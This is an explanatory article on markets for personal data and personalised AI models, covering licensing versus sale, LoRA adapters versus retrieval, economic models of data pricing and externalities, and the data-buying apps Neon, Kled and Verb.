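# Markets for personal data and personalised AI models

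## What is sold: data, models built from it, and access to them

In markets for personal data and personalised AI models, people receive money, or something else of value, for records of their lives or for AI models built from those records. Personal data is information about an identified or identifiable person, such as messages, photographs, voice recordings, purchases or a diary. A personalised model is adapted to one person. It is commonly called a digital twin when its purpose is to answer, speak or act as that person would. A contributor is anyone whose data, voice, style or answers go into a dataset or a model, whether or not they are paid.

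"Selling" can refer to several different transactions in these markets. Suppose a company wants to buy a diary that a woman has kept for twenty years. The simplest sale is a copy of the file, which the buyer can then read, search, train models on and copy again. She may instead grant only a licence, which lets the buyer use the diary on stated terms while she remains its owner. The licence may forbid resale or expire after a year. But the contract is her only protection, because nothing technical stops a buyer from breaking the terms, and she would seldom find out.

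Instead of selling her diary, a diarist could sell an adapter trained on it. An adapter is a small file of extra weights (the numerical values that determine how a model behaves) that a user attaches to a shared base model. The buyer then has a model that writes somewhat like her. She keeps the diary entries, although attackers can sometimes recover training text from a model. She can license the same adapter to someone else later, but she cannot get the first copy back.

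When a company sells only a model's answers, the buyer receives neither the model nor the data behind it. The company hosts the model on its own servers, and buyers pay for each question they send. The host can raise the price, block subjects, log the questions and switch the model off. If the host and the diarist are different parties, the host decides whether to switch it off, and the diarist has only as much control over that as their agreement gives her. A determined buyer can collect enough replies to train an imitation of the model.

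The diarist can also transfer her rights in the diary outright. The buyer then holds whatever rights the law lets her transfer, may resell them, and may be able to stop her from publishing the diary herself. She keeps only the control provided by the conditions she wrote into the sale and by any legal protections that a contract cannot remove.

*Rethinking Data Value* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes buyers of a trained model from buyers of its predictions. The difference matters most when the diarist changes her mind. A host can shut off access the same afternoon, but if the buyer has a file or an adapter, the diarist can only end the licence and trust the buyer to delete the copy.

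### Three ways to personalise a model

The cheapest way to make a model behave like the diarist does not change the model's weights. A developer writes instructions ("short sentences, dry about the weather") and connects the model to the diary through retrieval. For each question, a search program picks the few most relevant entries and places them in the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, used a search that scores records by the words they share with the query, and gave the model at most four of them. Retrieval needs no training, so a new entry is available as soon as she writes it, and an entry she deletes stops affecting the answers. Its technical limits, according to *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026), are delay and the length of text a model can take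 in. It also has a commercial limit, because whoever runs the model needs the diary for every question. A twin of this kind therefore suits hosted access and is hard to deliver to a buyer without the diary itself.

Fine-tuning instead trains an existing model further on a smaller set of data, which puts the diarist's habits into the weights. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Training requires storing three extra values for each weight, so it takes several times as much memory as running the model, and it produces a complete new copy of the model for each person.

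Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, avoided most of that expense with low-rank adaptation, now the leading way to make an adapter. A language model consists largely of big tables of numbers, or matrices. Take one of them, W, with d rows and k columns. Training leaves W fixed and learns only an addition to it:

W + BA

Here B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r, the rank, is small. The adapter therefore holds r × (d + k) values for this matrix, while W holds d × k. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4096 as a typical dimension and uses a rank of 8. If W is 4096 by 4096, it has 16,777,216 values, and the adapter has 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. The product BA is the same size as W, but each of its columns is a weighted sum of the same eight columns of B. The method is based on the guess that the difference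 between the base model and the adapted one is simple enough to fit this form.

The adapter stays small even though a whole model contains many such matrices. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) counts 4.19 million values in one user's adapter for Llama-2-7B, which itself has about seven billion. At two bytes per value, that is 8.4 megabytes, small enough to attach to an email, and adapters for 1,024 users take up about 8.6 gigabytes. For the much larger GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the stored file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. One base model with a hundred adapters took up 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. Because BA is simply added to the base model's weights, an operator can subtract one person's adapter and add another's on the same machine. Anyone else with the same base model can do this too, and *Semantic-guided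 LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes that the public sites Civitai and Hugging Face already offer a growing number of ready-made adapters.

The diarist may not need a company to make a model of her. Geyko and colleagues trained an adapter for a three-billion-parameter model on an iPhone 17 Pro, using one person's 405 product reviews. Training took 1.74 hours and 47% of a battery charge, and adapters trained on the phone improved scores as much as those trained on a server. The phone started with a model that had already learned the general task from many other users' records. Training on a history of 987 reviews drained a full charge before it finished. At the measured rate of about 0.011 seconds per token (a word piece), three passes over a million-word diary would take roughly twelve hours with the phone plugged in. She could then sell a model of herself without uploading the diary.

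It is less settled whether an adapter performs as well as full fine-tuning. *LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, calls it wasteful to use a terabit of weights to store what a gigabit or a megabit of training data adds. Hugging Face's guide to reproducing that work, also titled *LoRA Without Regret*, reports that a well-configured adapter can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the computation. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods change a model's weights in structurally different ways, so equal test scores do not make the resulting models equivalent. For training data the size of a diary, cost probably matters more than these differences.

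The choice between an adapter and retrieval has more effect on what the buyer gets. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (Deng, 2026) compared the two on the same personal histories. On Qwen3-4B, adapters typically raised the probability that the model gave to a writer's actual next token by 60%, while retrieval raised it by about 6%. Deng also asked about things that fifty invented users had never mentioned, such as a peanut allergy. Retrieval, with an instruction to admit when nothing relevant turned up, gave the right answer 99.0% of the time. Adapters were right 8.7% of the time, or 53.3% with a similar instruction, and otherwise tended to make up something plausible. On a second base model, Llama-3.1-8B, the adapters' gain in style vanished and their weakness about missing facts got worse. Tests on real records are also mixed. In Sui and colleagues' comparison, private adapters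 beat retrieval at predicting how people tag films (61.9% against 55.2%) but lost narrowly at sorting news articles. A buyer who wants the diarist's tone might reasonably try an adapter, but finding out what happened to her in 2014 requires the diary or a model that can search it.

Much of a person's adapter may also be common to other users. Sui and colleagues found that 32 patterns of change taken from other users' adapters accounted for 54 to 68% of the change in a new user's adapter, while 32 random patterns accounted for less than 1%. They then built a system with one large shared bank of adjustments and only eight numbers for each person, and it outscored private adapters on all six of their tasks. These tasks were narrow, such as predicting ratings and writing headlines, and a convincing imitation of a diarist may need more than eight numbers. But if the result holds, it shifts bargaining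 power from her to the platform, which owns the shared bank. Her eight numbers are useless without that bank, whereas an adapter works with any copy of the base model.

### Why data is an odd thing to sell

The diarist can sell copies of her diary to a thousand buyers and still have the diary, whereas she would lose a bicycle by selling it. Economists call goods like the diary nonrival. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, add that data is only partly excludable, because an owner can restrict access but copies are easy to make. They also note that heavy use can spoil data, for instance when test questions leak into training sets. Because the diary is nonrival, she can license it many times, but this also threatens her price, since any buyer could supply the same text at almost no cost.

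A diary usually records details about other people, such as a husband's temper or a friend's illness, and those people are not party to its sale. Such effects on others, known as data externalities, also lower the price of data, because a buyer may already have learned much about the diarist from someone else's records.

The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that a buyer cannot know what a piece of information is worth until he has it, and by then "he has in effect acquired it without cost". This is known as Arrow's information paradox. For example, if a diarist shows a company her diary before a sale, the company can copy what it needs and decline to pay, but if she refuses, it has to guess what the diary is worth.

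Arrow expected buyers to estimate the value of information from the average value of similar information, and *Conditional Recall* (2025) argues that this can make a market collapse. Suppose three diaries are worth $10, $50 and $90 to a buyer who cannot tell them apart, and each owner refuses to sell for less than her diary is worth. The buyer offers the average, $50, so the owner of the $90 diary withdraws. The remaining two are worth $30 on average, so the owner of the $50 diary withdraws too, leaving only the $10 diary. Reputations and samples can slow this process in real markets, but the owners of the best records still face pressure to withdraw.

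One remedy is to base payment on the data delivered. *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (2026) proposes an auction in which sellers state a price and a quality, and the buyer checks the claimed quality statistically against the delivered data. This protects the buyer from exaggeration, but by then the seller has handed over the data and depends on the buyer to honour the contract.

Software that inspects data and then forgets it would protect a seller better. Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, simulated a market in which AI agents read passages from 725 research papers, bought the useful ones and erased the rest. The agents produced better answers when they could inspect passages before buying. The erasing worked because the market controlled the agents' memory, but a seller cannot assume the same control over a real company's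 memory. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the buyer's and seller's agents inside tamper-resistant hardware that deletes everything if they fail to agree. According to the paper's analysis, this is safe only up to a certain value, above which breaking into the hardware is worth the risk. Neither scheme stops a buyer from passing on a copy he has paid for.

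Hosted access avoids part of the paradox without special hardware. A buyer can ask ten questions, judge the replies and decide not to buy, without ever receiving the diary. No inspection can settle whether the seller had the right to sell. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this legal opacity, meaning that licences, copyright clearance and the validity of consent can remain uncertain even after investigation.

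### Who takes part, and how they are paid

Four roles recur in these markets. The contributor supplies the data, voice or answers. An intermediary gathers contributions, negotiates and passes on money. A model builder trains or adapts the model, and the buyer uses the data, the model or its answers. One company often fills several of these roles. For example, Zheng and colleagues describe brokers that also supply data or services.

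Intermediaries exist partly because many buyers have little use for one person's diary. An analyst usually wants a representative sample of a population, as *Selling Privacy at Auction* (2010) puts it, but has to get the data from individuals who each put a different and private price on disclosure. The intermediary that assembles the sample is well placed to keep the proceeds.

Payment takes four main forms. A single fee gives the contributor a guaranteed sum but no share of later success. A per-unit price is set by the page, minute, track or question. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list video footage at $1 to $4 a minute, independent music at €0.30 to €2 a track, and HarperCollins books at $5,000 a title, which publisher and author split equally. A royalty depends on use or revenue, so the contributor shares the risk that nobody wants the model and usually has to trust someone else's accounts.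 An ownership stake gives the contributor part of the model or of the business that runs it, and its value depends on how the whole venture performs. Many people receive none of these and exchange their data for a free service.

Most large data deals have paid contributors nothing. Google pays the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year for access to what its users wrote, and the users get nothing. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined 24 major AI data deals and found that 7 paid the original creators. Journalists at the French newspaper *Le Monde* receive 25% of the deal revenue, a share they obtained through their union.

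## The proposal to pay for data as labour, and why prices may fall towards zero

The idea of paying people for data about themselves predates Google and Reddit. In *Markets and Privacy*, Laudon (1993) proposed a national information market for the United States. A company could keep using the records it had gathered for its own business, but to pass them on for another purpose, it would have to sell them on this market, in baskets covering about a thousand people each. Each participant would have a numbered account that received a share of each sale. The share would have a fixed minimum, because Laudon held that any invasion of privacy has some cost, but people could ask for more or refuse to sell. Most people would not have time for this, so "information fiduciaries" would manage their data for a fee, much as banks manage deposits.

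Laudon then published a version, *Markets and privacy* (1996), in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. As Laudon restated it in *Extensions to the Theory of Markets and Privacy* (1997), the central claim was that the law gave ownership of personal data to the wrong party. Companies owned the records they collected, and the people described in them had nothing to sell. Courts already let celebrities charge for the commercial use of their photographs, and Laudon wanted to extend this right to the "data images" of ordinary people. Companies objected that a name and address are worth nothing until somebody compiles them with others. Laudon replied that a thief who repairs and repaints a stolen car also adds value to it, but does not become its owner.

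The economic argument is that data collection resembles pollution. A factory that does not pay for the damage from its smoke will sell its goods too cheaply and make too many of them. Companies likewise did not pay for the junk mail, unwanted calls and loss of control caused by their trade in records, so they traded too much. Laudon mainly wanted to raise the cost of invading privacy, and did not expect people to earn much. The poor would sell more readily than the rich, but the price would probably be "so low as to not attract many sellers".

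Later writers cared more about the income. In *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that people should be paid for what they contribute online. In an article for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl suggested that if machines take over many occupations, supplying data might give people an income and a new source of meaning. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), by Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues including Lanier and Weyl, gave the idea its usual name, "data as labour". Companies treat data as capital that they create by watching people. On the "data as labour" view, users do part of the work, and paying them nothing weakens their reason to do it well and leaves the gains with a few firms.

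Treating data as labour also changes who sets the price. Laudon's seller has property and a broker, whereas a worker who faces one large employer has little power alone. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues call the big platforms monopsonists, meaning buyers so dominant that they can hold down what they pay. They propose competition, regulation and a data labour movement as remedies. In practice, such a movement would need data unions, which would negotiate for their members and could threaten to withhold data.

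A data dividend is a related but simpler idea. It would pay everyone a share of the money that companies make from data, regardless of what each person supplied. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, called for one in 2019. The payments may be small. If the $60 million a year that Google pays Reddit were split equally among a hundred million users, each would get 60 cents a year.

### The case for letting people own their data

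Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, modelled a whole economy and found results that favour individual ownership of data. In their model, consumption produces data, which makes firms more productive. For instance, each mile travelled in a self-driving car yields data that improves the car. Because data is nonrival, the same data could improve every other maker's cars at no extra cost, so society gains when many firms use it.

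Firms that own the data have a reason to hoard it, since a rival that learns from it may drive them out of business. Consumers do not have this worry, so they sell to every firm that will pay, up to the point where the loss of privacy outweighs the money. Initial ownership matters in Jones and Tonetti's model because they assume that a consumer cannot promise to sell to only one firm. If consumers could, bargaining might lead to the same result whoever owned the data at the start.

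The 2019 version of the paper includes a numerical example. Welfare here combines consumption and privacy.

| Who controls the data | Share of a firm's data that other firms use | Welfare compared with the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| A planner who maximises welfare | 56% | 100% |
| Consumers | 49% | 99.5% |
| Firms | 13% | 92.5% |
| Nobody may sell data | 0% | 39.6% |

Jones and Tonetti offer these figures as an illustration, not as a measurement of the American economy. They guessed that data accounts for about 5% of national income and assumed that sharing all of one's data with all firms would feel as bad as a 10% cut in consumption. The ranking is more reliable than the figures, because consumer ownership usually did better than firm ownership over a wide range of values for privacy and for the threat from rivals. Where it did worse, the difference was under 1%.

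The payment itself does little for consumers in this model. Firms know that each purchase gives the customer data to sell, so they charge more for the product. At the paper's baseline values, data is worth about 4.8% of national income, and the extra charge is about 4.8% of the price. The higher price cancels out the payment, but people still gain because firms that share data produce more. A government planning a data dividend would have to consider whether prices would rise in the same way.

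Jones and Tonetti leave out two things that are very important for personal data. Firms in their model cannot use what they learn to charge a customer more, and a person who sells her data gives up only her own privacy. They cite an experiment on how much people care about privacy, in which most of the MIT students surveyed would hand over the email addresses of three close friends for a free pizza, though their own example deliberately assumes that losing privacy does a lot of harm. The students were giving away their friends' data, so the price they accepted is weak evidence of what the friends would have asked.

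### When one person's sale exposes another

An example shows how much this omission can matter. Suppose a buyer wants to know two sisters' risks of falling ill, which have a correlation of 0.9. Each sister would lose $10 if the buyer knew her risk exactly, perhaps because her insurance would cost more. If the buyer knew it only in part, she would lose proportionally less. Partial knowledge is usually measured by the share of variance explained, which is the square of the correlation. Knowing one sister's risk therefore explains 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the variance in the other's.

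The elder sister sells first, for $10. The buyer can now explain 81% of the variance in the younger sister's risk, so the younger sister has already lost $8.10 without selling anything. Selling her own data would cost her only the remaining $1.90, so she will accept any offer above that.

Suppose the buyer gains $7 from full knowledge of each sister. It pays one sister $10 and the other $1.90 for information worth $14 in total, so it keeps $2.10. Together, the sisters lose $20 and receive $11.90. The trade leaves the three parties $6 worse off in total, even though everyone who signed a contract did so willingly.

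The buyer can increase its profit further by stopping after the first purchase. It then knows the elder sister's risk fully and the younger's at 81%, which is worth $7 + $5.67 = $12.67. Its profit rises to $2.67, while the younger sister receives nothing for her $8.10 loss. Laudon's accounts would not help her, because they credit a person when her record changes hands and hers never does. A minimum price of $10 a record would not help either, since the buyer already pays that and needs only one record.

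The buyer can also offer both sisters slightly more than $1.90 each at the same time. If each sister expects the other to accept, she concludes that most of her privacy is already lost, so she accepts too. The buyer pays about $3.80 in total and keeps about $10.20.

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) worked out the general case in *Too Much Data*. They assume that people's traits follow a normal distribution and may correlate, that each person's data measures her trait with some error, and that a platform makes take-it-or-leave-it offers. People differ in how much they value privacy. The price of someone's data then equals the value she puts on privacy multiplied by the extra information her sale reveals beyond what other people's sales already reveal. Each additional seller leaves the same or less to reveal, so prices fall or stay level as more people sell.

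Measurement error weakens the effect but does not remove it. At a correlation of 0.9, their formula gives each of two sellers about 44% of what one would receive alone. Buying from both therefore costs the platform less than buying from one, as it does at any correlation above about 0.85. At 0.9, the platform also keeps buying until people value their privacy about 2.8 times as much as the platform values the information.

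A low price alone does not prove that a trade is harmful. If each sister stood to lose $5 instead of $10, the buyer's $14 gain would exceed their joint $10 loss, and the trade would add $4 of value overall. The externality would then affect only who gets the money. If the buyer approached the sisters together and paid them 95 cents each, they would still be $8.10 worse off between them.

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a data market can harm society as a whole when people who care little about privacy resemble people who care a lot. The first group always sells, and its sales expose the second. In the paper's example, with ten people in each group, fairly weak correlations between the groups are enough that closing the market would raise total welfare. It also follows that a person who accepts a low price for her data may still value her privacy highly, because other people's sales may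 have left her little to protect.

### What happens with a thousand sellers

Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020), in *The Economics of Social Data*, studied how payments change as the number of sellers grows. In their model, an intermediary buys data about what consumers would pay for a product and resells it to the producer, who uses it to set prices. Part of each person's willingness to pay is common to everyone and part is individual. When the intermediary gets its preferred outcome, each consumer receives:

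payment = 3/8 × (G − G′)

G is the share of the variation in her willingness to pay that the producer can explain with everyone's data, and G′ is the share it can explain without hers. She therefore receives money only for what her data adds to everybody else's. (Data Shapley, a rule for dividing revenue, averages this kind of addition over all the orders in which people could join.)

Some round numbers show what the formula implies. Suppose that half of the variation is common and half individual, that both parts follow a normal distribution, that every consumer knows exactly what she would pay, and that one unit of the model's money is $100. If the intermediary strips out names, so that the producer learns only about the market as a whole, the formulas give these payments:

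| Sellers | Producer pays | All consumers receive | Each consumer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $37.50 | $37.50 | $18.75 |
| 10 | $137.50 | $37.50 | $3.75 |
| 1,000 | $12,512.50 | $37.50 | 3.75 cents |

The total payment stays exactly constant only for this even split. More generally, Bergemann and colleagues prove that when people's errors about their own tastes are independent, the total never exceeds a fixed limit. As the number of sellers grows, the payment to each person therefore falls towards zero, while the intermediary's profit grows in proportion to the number of sellers.

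This result depends on each consumer expecting the others to sell. If an intermediary could not rely on this expectation, it might approach people one at a time, paying the first for her whole loss and each later seller for what her data adds to the data already bought. In the example, the first of a thousand sellers would receive $37.50 and the last 3.75 cents. The total would rise to about $281, still about 2% of what the producer pays.

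Prices fall much less when the data identifies people. The producer can then charge each customer an individual price, and other people's records do not reveal the half of a customer's willingness to pay that is particular to her. With the same numbers, each of a thousand consumers would receive about $18.77 of the $25 that the producer pays for her record. The intermediary would keep about $6.23 a person, compared with $12.48 for anonymous data, so it prefers to anonymise the data. The fall towards zero therefore applies to data that a buyer uses in bulk, and much less to a model of one particular person, such as a digital twin, unless buyers would accept a model of somebody similar.

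The model can also produce too little trade. Suppose people's needs for a treatment are unrelated, but everyone misjudges its risks in the same way. Pooling their data would let them correct the shared mistake, and everyone could benefit. But no intermediary could profit from pooling it, because one person's record reveals nothing about a second person's needs unless the buyer also has the second person's data.

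All three models support individual ownership where a person's data reveals little about anyone else. Her price then reflects her whole loss, and she sells only if the buyer gains more than she loses. The models disagree about data that exposes others. Jones and Tonetti find that a ban on sales would be disastrous, because in their model shared data makes every firm more productive and the loss of privacy falls on the person who agreed to the sale. Acemoglu and colleagues find that a ban can help, because in their model much of the loss falls on people who did not agree. Which model fits better depends on the data. A collection of skin-cancer images, Jones and Tonetti's own example, seems closer to their model, while shopping records that help a seller guess what the neighbours will pay are closer to that of Acemoglu and colleagues.

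### Which deals pay people now

The 24 deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas documented allow a rough comparison with the theory. They write that 7 deals pay creators and the other 17 reward only intermediaries, but their table marks only 9 of those 17 as paying creators nothing. Three more are unclear, one pays some creators, one varies, and for two the question does not apply. The last is a legal settlement in which Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book, for books it had used without permission. Of the 16 deals with a plain yes or no, 7 pay creators. The sample includes only deals that became public, and it mixes content licences with purchases of whole companies.

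Six of the seven deals that pay creators involve separate works or commissioned labour: books, two sets of music tracks, two sets of video footage, and training data that Mercor hires experts to produce. The seventh is with *Le Monde*, whose journalists had a union. The deals that pay creators nothing include Reddit's posts, about 200 million images from the stock-picture site Freepik at 2 to 4 cents each, and anonymised patient records from the health company Tempus, which brought in $200 million over three years.

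This is roughly what Bergemann and colleagues' model would predict, since a particular book is harder to replace than one post or one patient record among millions. Copyright may also explain it. Authors and musicians often hold rights that a buyer has to license, while Reddit's users gave the company broad permission when they accepted its terms of service. The list is not enough to tell how much each explanation matters. Apps such as Neon, which buys recordings of phone calls, deal with individuals directly, so their prices show more directly what one person's data sells for.

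### Can bargaining or a mediator restore the price?

Competition between buyers, the first remedy Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues list, does not reliably work in the model of data externalities. Acemoglu and colleagues added a second platform to the model and found that the market could become less efficient, because some people join the smaller platform to avoid others whose data would reveal information about them, and everyone loses some of the benefit of sharing one platform.

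*Equilibrium Pricing in Oligopolistic Data Markets* (Ray Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues, 2026) shows that competition between sellers can also keep prices from ever settling. In its example, two sellers undercut each other to win many small buyers. Once prices are low enough, one seller does better by giving up the small buyers and charging a single rich buyer a high price. The other seller can then raise its price too, and the undercutting starts again. At any pair of prices, at least one seller could increase its revenue by more than 36% by changing its price. This is a worst case, and prices did settle in all of the paper's simulations of a market for news data. Still, rival data unions could not count on a steady price just because each had many members.

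A union is more promising if it can bind its members. Suppose the two sisters agree to refuse the offer of $1.90 each. Neither has a reason to break the agreement at that price, since she would lose $10 by selling alone. Acemoglu and colleagues also find prices at which it is stable for everyone to sell and also for everyone to refuse, and they assume that the platform gets the outcome it prefers. But the buyer can still break an informal agreement by offering one sister slightly more than $10. If a contract stops the sisters from selling separately, they will ask at least $20 for both records. The buyer gains only $14, so no sale takes place, which is better for the three of them combined. If the buyer instead gained $15 from each record, the sisters could bargain for a total between $20 and $30, rather than the $3.80 they would get separately.

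Having many consumers makes this much harder. In the earlier example with a thousand consumers, suppose 900 join a union and refuse to sell, while the other 100 sell. The producer can then explain 49.5% of the variation in what the members would pay, and other people's records could never explain more than 50%, however many there were. The strike therefore withholds almost none of the information that an anonymous dataset could have revealed. To succeed, a data union needs nearly everyone to join, or members whose data cannot be replaced by outsiders' data. Projects such as Vana, which pools people's data so that they can sell it together, face the same difficulty.

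A tax could help people whom a union cannot. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a separate tax on each person's sale would produce the best outcome, but the government would need to know how much every sale harms everyone else to set it. A single rate for all sales can shut down a harmful market, though it may also stop useful trades. If the government paid out the revenue as a data dividend, the younger sister would at least receive something when her sister sold data.

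Acemoglu and colleagues prefer a trusted mediator, to whom everyone would give their data. The mediator would alter the sellers' data before passing it on, so that it no longer helped to predict anything about people who had refused to sell. If only the elder sister sold, the mediator would subtract nine-tenths of the younger sister's risk score from hers, leaving a number uncorrelated with the younger sister's risk. The younger sister could therefore refuse to sell and lose nothing. A buyer who wanted full information about both would have to pay each of them $10, as if the other had never sold. In the model, a market run this way never does more harm than good overall.

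The mediator would need to hold the data of people who had refused to sell it, and to know how everyone's data correlates. Acemoglu and colleagues say that the scheme works only if people fully trust the mediator, but they do not say how it could earn that trust. Laudon's fiduciaries would have an easier job because they would handle only their own clients' data, but they could not protect anyone else.

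## Neon, Kled and Verb: apps that buy recordings, photos and browsing records

Several apps now buy data directly from individuals, who have no union or fiduciary to bargain for them. Neon buys phone calls, Kled buys photos and videos, and Verb buys records of what people do online. All three expect AI companies to be important customers.

### Neon: phone calls at 15 cents a minute

Neon records calls that users place through its app and sells the recordings to AI companies for training and testing models. According to Malwarebytes' *Neon App pays users to record their phone calls* (2025), Neon paid 15 cents a minute when only one person on the call used Neon and 30 cents when both did, up to $30 a day. Neon promised users hundreds or even thousands of dollars a year. Earning $1,000 at the lower rate takes about 111 hours of calls.

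Neon ranked 476th among social networking apps in Apple's US App Store on 18 September 2025. Within a week, 9to5Mac's *Bizarre app that pays you to share your audio calls* reported it in second place. More than 75,000 people downloaded it on its busiest day, according to Techlomedia's *Viral call recording app Neon pulled offline after major security flaw* (2025).

One commenter quoted by Malwarebytes suggested that two friends could discuss invented situations for an hour a day and make $900 a month. That figure is too high. At 30 cents a minute, an hour a day earns $540 over thirty days, and reaching the $30 daily limit takes 100 minutes. But the plan shows a weakness of paying by the minute. A model builder who wants to learn how people really talk on the phone could end up buying staged conversations. The daily limit only caps how much Neon pays such a pair for them.

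Neon promised never to sell personal data to third parties, and said that it removed names and numbers from recordings. But its privacy policy allowed it to share personal data with service providers and "trusted partners". Users who objected to a new use of their data would have to notice the change and opt out. If a user deleted the app without closing her account, Neon could still record her whenever another Neon user called her.

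On 25 September 2025, reporters from the technology site TechCrunch watched the traffic between Neon's app and its servers and found that the servers did not check whether logged-in users were entitled to the records they requested. Any user could obtain other people's phone numbers, the numbers they had called, and the recordings and transcripts of their calls. CyberInsider's *Call recording app Neon exposed all user communications in major leak* adds that the flaw also exposed the time, length and earnings of each call. Strangers could download some conversations through public web links. Engadget's *Call-recording app Neon goes offline after security flaw uncovered* reported that Neon's founder, Alex Kiam, took the servers down the same day. He told users that the service was paused but did not mention the flaw.

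Anyone with an account could therefore have accessed a half-hour call that earned its seller $4.50. The exposed records are also some of the better evidence about earnings, because they show that Neon credited users for particular calls. They do not show how much of that money users managed to withdraw.

### Kled: camera rolls and set tasks

Nitrility, a Delaware company, asks users of its iPhone app Kled for their whole camera roll. On the app's App Store page, *Kled*, it also invites them to connect their cloud storage so that new files upload automatically. Users can earn more from set tasks, which are labelled high, medium or low pay. They can withdraw their balance through PayPal, Venmo or a cryptocurrency wallet once it passes a threshold.

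Kled says that before it sells an upload, its software removes sensitive data, checks that the file is original and uses AI models to label its contents. It also says it tests AI models to find their weaknesses, then steers contributors towards data that would help, such as first-person video of household tasks. Kled names the team behind Google's NotebookLM, a research assistant, among its customers.

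Kled's store page promises that uploads are "licensed only for AI training". *Kled AI is accused of severe data privacy breaches* (MEXC, 2026), a Nigerian news report reposted by a cryptocurrency exchange, quotes terms of service that instead make users "irrevocably sell" their content. That would be an outright sale, which leaves users few rights to enforce. Another clause lets Kled reclaim a user's earnings if a local court finds her consent invalid, so users bear the risk that Kled's own contract is unlawful.

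Contributors' actual earnings are harder to establish. *Data startup Kled exits Nigeria citing widespread fraud and fake IDs* (Pluboard, 2026) quotes Kled as having paid "hundreds of thousands of people" and received more than a billion uploads. *US Data Firm Blacklists Nigeria After Allegedly Paying Out Thousands of Dollars* (Enengedi, 2026) reports the claim as hundreds of thousands of dollars over four months. One of these may be a garbled version of the other. If both were true of the same period, the average person received between about 20 cents and $5. The Nigerian report reposted by MEXC suggests that a consistent user could reach a payout of a million naira, several hundred dollars, but gives no example of anyone who did. *The Guardian* covered Kled's contributors in March 2026, and Kled lists the article on its website as company news.

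### Who pays for bad uploads

In May 2026 Kled withdrew from Nigeria and blocked everyone connecting from the country. Its founder, Avi Patel, said that a sample of 10 million Nigerian uploads was 94.2% fraudulent. People had sent black screens, duplicates, pictures from the internet and AI-generated images. Over one weekend, they submitted thousands of fake Japanese passports to the identity check. Patel put the fraud rate in Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines at under 10%.

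If Patel's figure is right, Kled had to check about 17 Nigerian files to find one it could sell, compared with barely more than one in the other countries. Advocate.ng's *Kled AI suspends Nigerian operations due to fraud allegations* quotes him as saying, "As a startup, we cannot absorb the cost of filtering". But the same figure implies that the sample contained about 580,000 genuine files, and the people who sent them also lost access. The ban locked out roughly 25,000 users, some of whom had unpaid balances or had submitted government identity documents. Files from people who failed the identity check reportedly stayed in processing, so a contributor could lose her payment without getting her data back.

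The fraud figures come only from Patel, and Enengedi notes that some Nigerians suspected exaggeration or a publicity stunt. A second article that MEXC reposted accepts that fraud occurred but blames Kled's design, which paid people by the volume and quality of their uploads in a country where many badly needed money. The article argues that a company that advertised fast fraud detection should have been able to remove the offenders without banning everybody. Kled had also paid large sums before it acted, which suggests that it bought at least some of the bad files.

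Apps like these can protect themselves by capping earnings, as Neon did, or by delaying payment until a file has passed inspection. Kled's restriction to iPhones makes it more expensive to run dozens of fake accounts, whether or not the company intended this. Identity checks make it harder to open a second account, but they also require honest users to hand over a passport before selling a photo. None of these measures ties payment to a file's usefulness, which is the aim of formal rules such as Data Shapley.

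### Verb: from a monthly fee to a price the user sets

Verb began as a project of Generation Lab, a polling company in Washington, D.C., that studies young people. TheFutureParty's *Verb.AI Pays Gen Zers For Their Data* describes the first version, which offered users at least $50 a month, depending on how much they used the internet. Users installed a tracker that followed what they browsed, bought and streamed. Verb then built a digital twin of each user, which companies could question through a chat window. A company testing a new drink could ask many twins whether they would buy it, without contacting the users themselves. Other firms now build twins specifically for market research.

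In August 2026, Verb opened a marketplace where users set their own price for their data, according to Axios' *Verb lets you sell your data to AI labs for training*. Users still install a tracker, but they can switch off categories such as searches. Verb suggests a price based on how much they share, and any company they haven't blocked can then buy the data. Verb excludes passwords, text messages and health data from its analysis. Its chief executive, Cyrus Beschloss, expects AI labs to be the biggest buyers.

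A user who sets her own price instead of accepting $50 a month takes on more risk. The monthly fee arrived whether or not any company wanted her data, while the marketplace pays only if someone buys it. She also has little basis for choosing a price, so she will probably rely on the estimate from Verb, which needs sales. If she asks too much, a buyer can turn to similar users instead. Axios notes that earlier attempts to pay consumers directly for their data struggled to catch on.

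A user can block a particular company from buying their records, but that company may still get them from another buyer unless the contract forbids resale and somebody enforces it.

### The person at the other end of the call

A phone call contains two people's data, and Neon usually paid only one of them. The company said it recorded just the user's side unless both people had the app. Malwarebytes doubted Neon could do this reliably and advised users to tell the other person about the recording to avoid legal trouble. In some American states, including California, recording a private call generally requires everyone's consent.

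Even recording only one side of a call would not have fully protected the other person. A user who says "So the biopsy was positive? When do you tell the children?" reveals the other person's biopsy result. The security flaw also exposed the numbers that users had called. Certo's *Viral Call Recording App Neon Pulled After Massive Data Breach* reports that some users appeared to have recorded long, real conversations without the other person's knowledge. People who had never heard of Neon therefore faced much the same exposure as its users, but were not paid.

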